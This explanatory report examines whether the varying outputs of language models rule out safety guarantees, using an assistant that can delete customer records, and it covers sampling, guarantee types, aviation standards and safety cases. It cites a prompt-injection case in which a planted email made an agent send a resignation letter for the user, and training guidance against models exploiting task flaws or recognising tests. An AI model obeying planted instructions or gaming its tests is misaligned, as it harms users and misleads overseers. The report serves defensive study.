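# Non-determinism in AI systems and whether it rules out safety guarantees

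## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A computer system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input, as most AI systems that produce text can. A person who asks a chatbot the same question twice will often get two differently worded answers, and sometimes two that disagree. Many engineers, buyers and officials conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system. This conclusion matters in practice because companies now connect language models (programs that produce text by predicting how it continues) to tools that send email, move money and change databases.

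People make the claim in different words. Greig Cowan, a head of AI and data science innovation, wrote in 2025 that generative AI brings an "inherently stochastic (random) component" into software, whereas in traditional software "the same output can always be guaranteed for the same input". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) discusses a browser in which a model clicks and types for the user. It says that the nature of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said of safety tests that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings the testers chose.

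These are three different complaints. Cowan's is that the same input can produce different outputs. OpenAI's is about inputs that an attacker writes, and "deterministic" in that sentence seems to mean something closer to "certain" than to "repeatable". Mallen's is about whether test results hold in real use, and it would stand even if the model gave the same answer every time. Popular accounts tend to merge these complaints. The security company Snyk, in *Beyond Predictability*, describes models that give "different outputs for identical inputs, making their behavior inherently unpredictable", but the step from varying outputs to inherent unpredictability needs its own argument.

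The claim is also made in mathematical form. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof to that effect by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) say that a general assurance of a perfect guardrail is impossible, but that designers can enforce particular policies exactly. The rest of this section covers the ordinary form of the claim and the terms needed to test it, and leaves aside what those theorems assume.

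### An assistant that can delete customer records

Suppose a company gives its support staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their records, and can change a record by writing a command that the company's software carries out. One of these commands deletes a record. The company's most important requirement is that the assistant must never delete a record unless an authorised employee has approved that deletion.

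A safety property is a statement that some specified bad event never happens in a run. Here, a run is one job, from the first message to the last action, and the bad event is the deletion of a record without approval. This property doesn't cover whether the assistant is polite or gets the refund policy right. Two runs can both satisfy it even if they differ in every sentence. If two runs are identical up to the last command, that command can still delete a record in only one of them.

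The failure probability is the chance that one run violates the property, for a given prompt or distribution of prompts. A guarantee is a justified statement that, under stated assumptions, the property holds always or with at least a stated probability.

The example resembles products on sale. OpenAI says a hijacked browser agent could edit or delete files in the cloud. It also tells users that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

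### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), describes large language models as algorithms that predict the next most likely word or part of a word from the previous context. This is nearly right, but it merges two steps that must be separated to see where the randomness enters.

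In the first step, a mathematical function takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Training determines the numbers inside that function, and they do not change while the model writes. A short formula turns the scores into probabilities. In the second step, the software picks one token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random according to those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and repeats both steps until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The randomness therefore comes from sampling. The function computes the same scores whenever it is given the same text, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware and by how a service groups its requests.

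Temperature is the setting that spreads or concentrates the probabilities before the draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the usual formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Take an artificially small case. The assistant's text so far ends with "The customer wants the account closed, so I will", and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "ask", "archive" and "delete". At temperature 1 let their probabilities be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Changing the temperature to T amounts to raising each of these to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 that means squaring them, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46.

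| Temperature | "ask" | "archive" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software simply takes the most probable token.

Computers usually make the draw with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Suppose a seed gives 0.93 as its first number between 0 and 1. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are laid end to end, "ask" covers 0 to 0.60, "archive" covers 0.60 to 0.90 and "delete" covers the rest, so 0.93 selects "delete". At temperature 0.5, the same number selects "archive". Another seed that gives 0.42 selects "ask" at every temperature in the table.

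Amer and colleagues formally define a generator as a computable function G(u, r) of the prompt u and the seed r. The prompt and seed together determine the output, so fixing only the prompt leaves a set of possible outputs, one for each seed (some of them identical). A safety property can hold for one seed and fail for another, so anyone who wants it to hold in general has to consider the whole set.

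Two features of the arithmetic matter for the claim. First, small differences grow. *IT's forensic plumbing test*, a 2026 column in the Financial Express, describes how a different token at one point influences the next choice, and so on through the response. Second, the exponential of a finite score is never zero, so at any temperature above 0 the formula gives every token some probability, however absurd the token would be in context. Many operators add a rule that discards the least probable tokens before the draw.

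The assistant's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all complete runs in which a record disappears without approval. The 0.10 in the table is not that probability, because no single token determines whether a run fails. A sentence that continues with "delete" may go on "nothing until a manager agrees", and one that continues with "ask" may go on "the database to remove the record".

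### Deterministic, random, non-deterministic, unpredictable

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the specified inputs and starting state are the same. A pocket calculator is an everyday example. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on which inputs are specified. In the model of Amer and colleagues, the generator is deterministic if the specified inputs are the prompt and the seed, but generally not if only the prompt is specified. Two people can disagree about whether an assistant is deterministic and both be right if one controls the seed and the other sees only a chat window.

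A random process is one whose outcome depends on chance, with some probability for each possibility. Rolling a six-sided die is random, but it never gives a seven. We can't tell how wide a process's range of outcomes is just from knowing that it is random.

"Non-deterministic" is the broader term. It describes a system that can give different outputs for the same specified inputs, whether through random choice or through conditions the user does not see. A navigation app that proposes different routes between the same two addresses on two mornings is non-deterministic to the driver. The app need not contain any random step, since the traffic changed and was not one of the inputs the driver specified. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of a risk framework for the finance industry, gives the example of a support assistant that answers one user's billing query definitively and gives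 another user an ambiguous or conflicting answer. The users cannot tell whether the discrepancy came from a random draw or from a difference in their account data, but the cause matters to whoever has to fix it.

A system is unpredictable if the person judging it cannot in practice foresee what it will do, even if it is deterministic. For example, the same number always opens a stranger's combination lock, but a passer-by does not know which number. Unpredictability therefore depends on the observer, while the other three properties do not once the inputs are specified. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction between repeatability and understanding in medical AI, describing models that do not generate content as "generally considered reproducible, even if not fully explainable or transparent". Conversely, outcomes that are unpredictable one at a time can be predictable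 in total, which is why a casino cannot foresee one spin of a roulette wheel but can forecast a year's takings quite well.

Other writers use these terms differently. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester who argues that nobody should use current AI for serious applications, calls a system stochastic if the same input will not always lead to the same output. This report calls such a system non-deterministic, because hidden conditions, and not only chance, could make its output vary.

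Computer scientists also use "non-deterministic" in another sense, which can mislead a reader who meets it in a proof. In the theory of programs, a description is non-deterministic when it leaves a choice open. For example, "Handle the three waiting requests in any order" allows six orders. It attaches no probabilities to them, and the machine that runs the program may always use the same one. A proof that such a program is safe shows that the bad event happens under none of the choices, so it needs no estimate of how likely each one is. Computer scientists routinely reason about non-determinism in this sense. (The convention differs for the non-deterministic machines of complexity theory, which count as solving a problem if at least one series of choices leads to a solution.) A language model's sampling step fits the description if one ignores the probabilities and considers only which tokens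 could come next. It is much harder to determine whether such a proof is feasible for a model with billions of internal numbers.

### Reading (a): outputs vary, so tests prove nothing

Set out as an argument, the version about testing runs like this.

1. The assistant can give different outputs for the same prompt.
2. A test of a prompt shows one output.
3. So a passed test leaves open what the assistant will do when the same prompt comes again.
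4. So tests prove nothing about whether the assistant deletes records without approval.

The third line does follow from the first two. If the assistant wrongly deletes a record in one run out of ten on some prompt, a single test of that prompt will miss the error nine times in ten. Boiten writes that a correct output shows that a stochastic system can respond correctly to the input, but not that it will do so "always or frequently enough". Some second-hand evidence suggests that the effect is real for safety behaviour. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of a December 2025 study by Erik Larsen, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts he tried led a model to refuse in some runs and comply in others as he varied seed and temperature. The same summary reports that a single run misclassified only 7.6 percent of prompts.

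The step to the fourth line needs more support. If "prove" has its mathematical meaning, the line is true, but it is also true of perfectly repeatable programs on untested inputs, so non-determinism has little to do with it. If the line means that tests supply no evidence at all, it is true only if the outputs a tester sees carry no information about later outputs. That could happen if the company changed the model or the temperature after the test, if customers wrote messages quite unlike the test prompts, or if the model behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. A tester who repeats each prompt many times under the conditions of actual use does get evidence about later outputs, and the strength of that evidence is a statistical question.

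*Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) is an engineer's account of giving up the objection that AI-written code is a problem because outputs vary, on the ground that the result has to be exact but the means of reaching it can vary. Similarly, the assistant's wording may vary as long as its deletions always match approvals. This distinction helps only if someone has an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a given output violates the safety property. An oracle for deletions seems easy to build, since a program can compare the database log with the list of approvals. Building one for a property such as "never gives harmful advice" is far from easy.

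### Reading (b): some chance of harm remains, so nothing is guaranteed

1. In every run there is some chance, however small, that the assistant deletes a record without approval.
2. A guarantee requires that chance to be zero.
3. So nobody can guarantee that the assistant will not do it.

This argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises. The formula for temperature gives the first premise some support. If every token keeps a positive probability, so does every sequence of tokens within the length limit, including the command that deletes a record. But a command is only text until the company's software carries it out. The premise is true of the whole system only if nothing between the model and the database reliably stops an unapproved deletion, and no rule excludes the command from sampling.

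Some arguments for the first premise do not depend on randomness. William Softky, who has worked with neural-network equations since 1985, argues in Fair Observer that such systems blend numbers continuously and so cannot follow a hard-edged rule. In his view, a guardrail suited to them "would make disaster less likely, but not prevent it". His case rests largely on metaphor, and it concerns rules inside or around the model's text, so it does not obviously extend to a lock on a database. OpenAI gives a more concrete demonstration, in which its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf. This failure does not require randomness in the model's output. A model at temperature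 0 could fail in the same way every time, and the remaining uncertainty would be whether such an email arrives.

The second premise is about what should count as a guarantee. Some people will accept only "never". Smith (2026) argues in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera* that "We can't guarantee that a person will never cross a red line", and that we can't guarantee it of neural networks for the same reasons. If he is right, a company that demands zero risk from an AI system doesn't get it from the employees who delete its records now, either. Other people want a number, and may not get one. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives at a hearing to quantify the risk of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know", and added that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would be equally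 unacceptable and that developers should have an "extremely strong case" for human control before training a model. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

The hearing was about catastrophe, but the same gap exists in the smaller case of customer records. Demands for zero probability, a stated small probability and a strong argument are all different, and the second premise is true only of the demand for zero. Amer and colleagues want policymakers to ask anyone who offers an assurance, "What, precisely, is being assured?"

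### Reading (c): nobody can know in advance what the system will do

1. Nobody can work out beforehand what the assistant will do on every input it may meet.
2. Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system without working that out.
3. So nobody can guarantee that the assistant will never delete a record without approval.

This argument does not depend on random choice. It would be just as strong if a company fixed the seed and removed every other source of variation, so that identical prompts produced identical outputs.

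There are good reasons to accept its first premise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, far too many to test. Software engineers also judge their tests by coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Boiten argues that coverage has no meaningful equivalent for a neural network, because the entire network takes part in every computation. He adds that knowing the precise formula for each artificial neuron does little to explain what the network as a whole does. The difficulty probably grows with the size of the system. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents together, introduces "a lot more sources of variance". In Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further and claims to have proved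 that nobody can know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves.

Somani (2026), in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, uses an example from outside machine learning to show the limits of sampling. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme to recover welfare debts, ran across hundreds of thousands of cases and appeared to work. But it relied on an invalid assumption about how to average income over time, and it issued false debt notices until the government shut it down. The example also shows that sampling has these limits even when outputs do not vary, since the flaw he describes was in a rule, and running the same case twice would not have exposed it.

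The second premise looks weaker, because one can sometimes establish a fact about all of a system's outputs without predicting any of them. Few people can multiply 48,316 by 90,274 in their heads, but anyone can tell that the answer is even, because the product of two even numbers is always even. So reading (c) holds only if the assistant's replies are unpredictable and nobody can establish the fact about deletions another way, whether by a proof about the model or by a limit in the software around it.

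Boiten is pessimistic about the model itself, because he sees no internal structure in current networks that relates meaningfully to what they do and that a proof could use. He still accepts networks as components of larger systems, in limited scopes where something else can reliably detect and manage their errors. Somani puts his hope in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving statements about programs. He claims that they can show certain kinds of behaviour are impossible within a defined boundary, but not that a system will never do anything bad. For the assistant, that boundary would have to include the delete command and the record of approvals, and it could exclude nearly everything the assistant writes.

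## Deciding what kind of guarantee is being asked for

Suppose a company asks a supplier to guarantee that its assistant will never delete a customer record without approval. The company may mean at least four different things. Each requires different details to be specified, and different evidence would disprove it.

| Guarantee for the assistant | What it ranges over | What the parties must specify | What would refute it |
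|---|---|---|---|
| **Never:** no run deletes a record without approval | Every input, every seed and every hidden condition | The bad event, the set of inputs, and the version and settings of the system | One unapproved deletion |
| **Rare on each prompt:** whatever the prompt, the chance of an unapproved deletion is at most one in a million | Every prompt, with the chance taken over the random draws and hidden conditions | The number, the set of prompts, the sampling settings, and what counts as one run | One prompt on which the chance is higher |
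| **Rare in use:** at most one job in a million ends in an unapproved deletion | Jobs that arrive according to a stated distribution | The number, the distribution, and the period it describes | A clearly higher rate in a representative sample of those jobs |
| **Impossible under assumptions:** if the database carries out only deletions that match a recorded approval, and only authorised employees can record one, no record disappears without approval | Everything the model could write while the assumptions hold | The assumptions, and who keeps each of them true | An unapproved deletion while every assumption held |

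Let x stand for everything the assistant reads in a job, r for the random draws and other hidden conditions, and B for an unapproved deletion. "Never" means that B does not happen for any x or r. "Rare on each prompt" means that P(B | x) ≤ ε for every x, where ε is the agreed limit. "Rare in use" means only that P(B) ≤ ε when x comes from a stated distribution D. The conditional guarantee means that B does not happen for any x or r as long as a list of assumptions A is true.

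A low failure rate in use can hide a high failure probability on a particular prompt. Suppose the assistant wrongly deletes a record only when it gets one oddly worded request, and then in one run out of ten. If this request makes up one job in 100,000, the rate in use is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, which meets the limit. The guarantee for each prompt still fails, because the failure probability on that request is 100,000 times the limit. A hostile customer who discovers the wording can send it repeatedly and succeed about once in ten tries, because the attack changes the distribution of requests. A supplier who quotes an average rate has therefore not addressed a buyer's concern about prompt injection.

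One unapproved deletion refutes a guarantee that such deletions never happen, but not a claim that they are rare. Repeated failures soon refute that claim too. If the chance of failure on some prompt were one in a million, the probability of three or more failures in 1,000 runs of that prompt would be about 1.7 in ten billion, so a buyer who saw three could safely reject the claim.

A conditional guarantee is only as useful as its assumptions. "If the model makes no mistakes, it will delete nothing wrongly" is true but useless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that identifying what a system assumes about its environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering it. For example, an administrator's forgotten clean-up script might delete records by a route that bypasses the approvals. If an assumption fails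 in a fraction δ of runs, and the bad outcome B is impossible in all the others, then P(B) ≤ δ. The buyer still faces some probability of failure, but it now depends on access rights and a fairly small program, not the model.

### Numbers that engineers already work to

Safety engineers rarely promise unconditionally that a system will never cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands.

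The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of only about 10^-9 per flight hour. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this figure to the requirement that no such failure be expected in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A modern type makes about 10^8 to 10^9 flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the fleet flies up to roughly 1.5 billion hours. One failure in that time is a rate of a little under 10^-9 per hour. Regulators allow higher rates for less serious failures, about 10^-7 per flight hour for those classed as hazardous and 10^-5 for those classed as major.

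The company can derive a target for its assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 jobs a day, or 3.65 million in ten years, and the company wants no more than a 1 percent chance of any unapproved deletion in that time. The limit must then be about 2.7 × 10^-9 per job. A limit of one in a million, which looked strict in the table, would allow between three and four unapproved deletions over the ten years.

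Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment. A safety function is a protective action, such as shutting a valve when the pressure rises too far. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

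| Level | Chance of failing when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

In continuous use, the weakest level permits one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years. All of these figures are above zero, even those for equipment that shuts down chemical plants. Each figure applies to a single protective function, not a whole product. For the assistant, the natural function to apply them to is the check that compares a delete command with the list of approvals.

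Besides meeting a numerical safety target, commercial aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. By that standard, an assistant that can erase a record with one wrong command is poorly designed, no matter how rarely the model writes that command.

### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, as when a relay contact wears out. Engineers can estimate the failure rate by counting how many relays of one type fail in a million hours. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation, and it recurs under the same circumstances until somebody corrects the mistake. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic.

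The standard deals with systematic failures by prescribing methods. At higher integrity levels, it recommends more rigorous techniques for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing the software, including formal proof. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, takes a similar approach. It grades software from level A to level E by the worst consequence of a failure, and sets 71 objectives for level A but only 26 for level D. It warns that these levels are not failure rates and should not be used as such in a safety calculation.

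The number comes back when an engineer has to say how safe the whole system is. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that examining a design gives confidence that it contains few or no faults, and that this confidence supports a prediction of few failures. Suppose reviewers have grounds to put the chance that the approval check contains any relevant fault at no more than 1 percent, and that such a fault would let through a wrong deletion in no more than one job in 10,000. The chance of a wrong deletion by this route is then at most one in a million per job. (Testing alone could not support a figure such as 10^-9, because it would take far too long.)

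A model that samples its output resembles both the relay and the program. Like the relay, it has a definite probability of failing, so it may fail on one run and not on the next, even with the same prompt. But that probability comes from the model's internal numbers and settings, which are part of its design, rather than from any degradation. Every copy therefore has the same weakness until someone retrains or reconfigures it.

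This affects how much safety a company gains by adding a second copy. If two relays each fail independently once in a million demands, both fail together once in a trillion, so the second relay makes the system a million times safer. Suppose the company instead runs two copies of the assistant with different seeds, and carries out a deletion only if both issue the command. On the odd request from the earlier example, each copy errs one time in ten, so both err one time in a hundred. Since that request is one job in 100,000, the pair fails once in ten million jobs, which is only ten times safer than a single copy. The gain is smaller because both copies have trouble with the same request, even though they draw their tokens independently.

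If the company set the temperature to 0 and removed every other source of variation, the failure would become purely systematic. The unusual request would then cause a wrong deletion either every time or never. The fault would be easier to reproduce and repair, but somebody would still have to find it. It seems best to treat a sampled model as a design with a failure rate, and to ask both how its developer built and checked it and how often it fails.

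Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical about what such evidence can show. They think it is not currently feasible to assure that machine-learning components are free of faults, and they regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would rely on proofs, as speculative. Their reason is that developers arrive at a model's behaviour experimentally, from a limited set of examples, and cannot understand its internal workings in detail. Like reading (c), this reason does not depend on randomness.

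### What aviation guidance asks of machine learning

If high assurance required repeatable outputs, aviation guidance would probably include that requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its early expectations for machine learning in a Concept Paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not yet definitive guidance.

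EASA distinguishes determinism, which means that identical inputs produce identical outputs, from predictability, which is the degree to which someone can correctly forecast the system's state in quantitative terms. It notes that missing information or excessive complexity can limit predictability.

The paper also asks for robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, including rare cases, data unlike the training data, and deliberate attacks. A related property, stability of the model, has a mathematical definition:

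‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are the model's outputs, and δ and ε are small positive limits. If two inputs are closer together than δ, the outputs must be closer together than ε. For example, if a system estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway, altering a few pixels should shift the estimate only slightly. A deterministic network can fail this test by giving the same absurd answer every time those pixels change. A system whose estimates vary at random by a few centimetres is not deterministic, but it may still be accurate enough for landing.

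Two other ideas in the paper are easy to confuse with repeatability. One is the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the component is supposed to work, including the range and distribution of each. It corresponds to the distribution D in the table. The other is offline learning, in which the developer freezes the model before it enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A frozen model is easier to assess because the version in service is the one the assessors examined. But freezing a model does not make its outputs repeatable, since a frozen language model still samples them.

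DO-178C dates from 2011 and does not deal with machine learning. It assumes that developers write down each required behaviour, trace the code to those requirements, and compare test results with expected results. A test that checks for one exact result is poorly suited to sampled output, although a test can also check for a property, such as "no deletion without approval". Making the model repeatable would fix that problem but leave a larger one, because developers cannot trace the values of the model's billions of internal numbers to written requirements.

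Guidance for language models is still at an early stage. Issue 02 applies only to machine learning, including deep learning, and leaves some other techniques, including generative language models, for later. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives a second-hand summary of the draft's opening chapters. It reports that the draft also covers language models, under strict limits on how critical their function may be, and that EASA admits nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". Binding rules are separate from this guidance, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and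 Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

On this evidence, EASA treats repeatability as one property among several, and its definitions of robustness and stability set requirements that are harder to meet. Certifiers still have reason to care about repeatability, because accident investigators want to reproduce what a system did and engineers want to confirm that a repaired fault is gone. None of this suggests that a regulator would accept a sampled language model in a function whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

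### Safety cases

A target such as 10^-9 and a record of careful development still have to be combined into an argument that the system is safe. In many industries, a document called a safety case sets out this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

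Bloomfield and Rushby break the structure into claims, evidence and argument. A main claim rests on smaller claims, and these rest on still smaller ones or on observations, measurements and experiments. For the assistant, the main claim could be that no record disappears without approval. Three smaller claims might support it:

- The database carries out a delete command only if it matches a recorded approval. The evidence could be a proof or a detailed review of the checking program, together with tests.
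- Only authorised employees can record an approval. The evidence could be the access settings and an audit of them.
- Nothing else can delete records. The evidence could be a complete list of the accounts and programs that have permission to do so.

None of these three claims requires the assistant to give the same answer twice. The argument also has to explain why the claims are enough. A reviewer might object that an employee can approve a hundred deletions at once without reading them. Every component would then meet its specification, and the company would still lose records it meant to keep. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, and say these often happen because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

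AI developers have begun to borrow the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This difficulty is closer to the complaint that nobody can foresee what the system will do than to a concern about varying outputs, which OpenAI did not cite.

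The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. They should repeatedly use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run during training. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Live monitoring should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

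Most of these are methods of the kind that IEC 61508 prescribes against systematic failures. They would form part of the evidence in a safety case, but somebody would still have to name the bad event and argue that the methods make it rare enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the discussion to deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse for public release. A safety case about how OpenAI trained the model would be useful background for the company with the assistant, but it could not show who can record an approval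 in the company's own database.

### Whether only zero risk deserves the name

Someone may object that any promise weaker than "never" is a forecast, and that calling it a guarantee is misleading. A customer whose record is lost is not helped by learning that a million others kept theirs. Most customers will also hear "guarantee" as "never", even when the supplier guarantees "at most one in a million", and the supplier may have chosen the distribution that makes that figure look good.

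The complaint about wording is fair, and a supplier should state the number and the distribution next to the word. But zero risk is a poor standard for judging AI systems because no physical system meets it. Aircraft do not, and neither does a conventional program with a flawless proof, because the proof assumes working hardware and hardware fails at random. If "guarantee" means zero risk without conditions, nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system, but nobody can guarantee the safety of a lift or a pocket calculator either. A buyer therefore learns nothing about AI in particular from the claim, which does not depend on non-determinism.

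A conditional guarantee can legitimately promise zero failures of a specific kind. For example, a proof can show that the approval check never passes an unapproved command, whatever the model writes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The remaining risk lies in those assumptions, which the company can examine to reduce it. British safety practice similarly accepts some remaining risk, but asks operators to make it as low as reasonably practicable. The definition of a safety case also allows for some risk by requiring a system to be "acceptably safe".

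How much remaining risk is acceptable is only partly a technical question. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, but Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby, who quote him, infer that such cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. People can reasonably be this strict, and stricter still about irreversible harm, but even a standard 1,000 times higher allows some risk.

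The company therefore has to decide which guarantee to ask for, and the choice can differ between behaviours. Deletion is a single, well-defined command that passes through software the company controls, so the company can reasonably insist on the conditional guarantee and on evidence for each assumption. It has no such checkpoint for bad advice about refunds, so a stated rate over its own customers' requests is probably the most it can get. If hostile customers could profit from the bad advice, the company should also ask for a limit on the rate for each prompt, which will be much harder for a supplier to support.

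## Finding why the same prompt gives different answers, and removing the causes

Suppose the company sends the same customer message to a trial copy of its assistant twice. On Monday the assistant asks an employee to approve a deletion, but on Tuesday it writes the delete command straight away. The difference could come from random sampling, a change to the model or its settings, a change in something else the model reads, or rounding in the arithmetic. An investigator should check these causes in that order, because rounding errors are tiny and hard to detect until everything else is held constant.

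### Sampling

The quickest test is to set the temperature to 0 and send the message a hundred times. If the answers now match, sampling caused the variation, and the company can decide whether to keep sampling for the sake of varied wording.

A fixed seed should also make the answers repeat, even at a higher temperature, but this depends on how the server assigns random numbers. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*CORUN*, 2026) point out that a request can move to another slot in the batch while the model is still writing. If the random numbers belong to the slot, the request gets different numbers after the move despite its fixed seed. Their system ties the numbers to the request instead.

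SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, also has a sampler designed for fixed seeds. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that its seeded outputs changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the batch used a different sampling rule. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. Temperature 0 is therefore a safer test than seeded sampling.

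### Changes to the model or its settings

A company that rents a model over the internet often can't see what the provider changes. The provider might install a newer version, store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or edit hidden instructions that precede the user's message. The company can check for such changes by sending the same prompts at temperature 0 every day and recording the answers by date. If the answers shift on one date and stay shifted, the provider probably changed something, but variation within the same hour more likely has another cause.

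*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which outsiders compared a model's outputs over repeated queries to detect whether its provider had substituted a cheaper or less precise version.

A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep the model fixed, but it also has to keep the software fixed. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) compared versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip tested. Among the sources of numerical difference, the format and precision of the stored numbers had the largest effect, followed by the software for attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones), and then the type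 of chip. Batch size had one of the smallest effects. An investigator who finds a large shift in the probabilities should therefore look for a change of precision before checking the server's load.

### Tool results and other changing surroundings

Besides the customer's message, the assistant reads the customer's record, the results of database searches, earlier messages and perhaps the date. If the employee sent the same request on Monday and Tuesday, and the customer paid an invoice in between, the model received two different texts.

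To check, the company needs a log of the exact tokens that reached the model at every step. The investigator compares the logs of the two runs and finds the first place where they differ. If a tool result differs before the model has written anything different, something outside the model changed. If the model's text differs first, that may have caused any later differences in tool results, for example by making the assistant search for something else. A database may also return the same rows in a different order, which can affect the answer.

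For a test, the company can record the tool results and replay them. It would not want to do this in live use, because an assistant that ignored a new payment would be useless.

### Rounding, and why other people's requests affect it

If the temperature is 0 and the model, settings and input text are the same, the likely remaining cause of different answers is arithmetic. A model computes each token's score from many long sums. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions.

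Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the score for "delete" is the sum of 40.0, 0.04, −38.0 and 0.04. The exact total is 2.08.

| Order | Steps | Score for "delete" |
|---|---|---|
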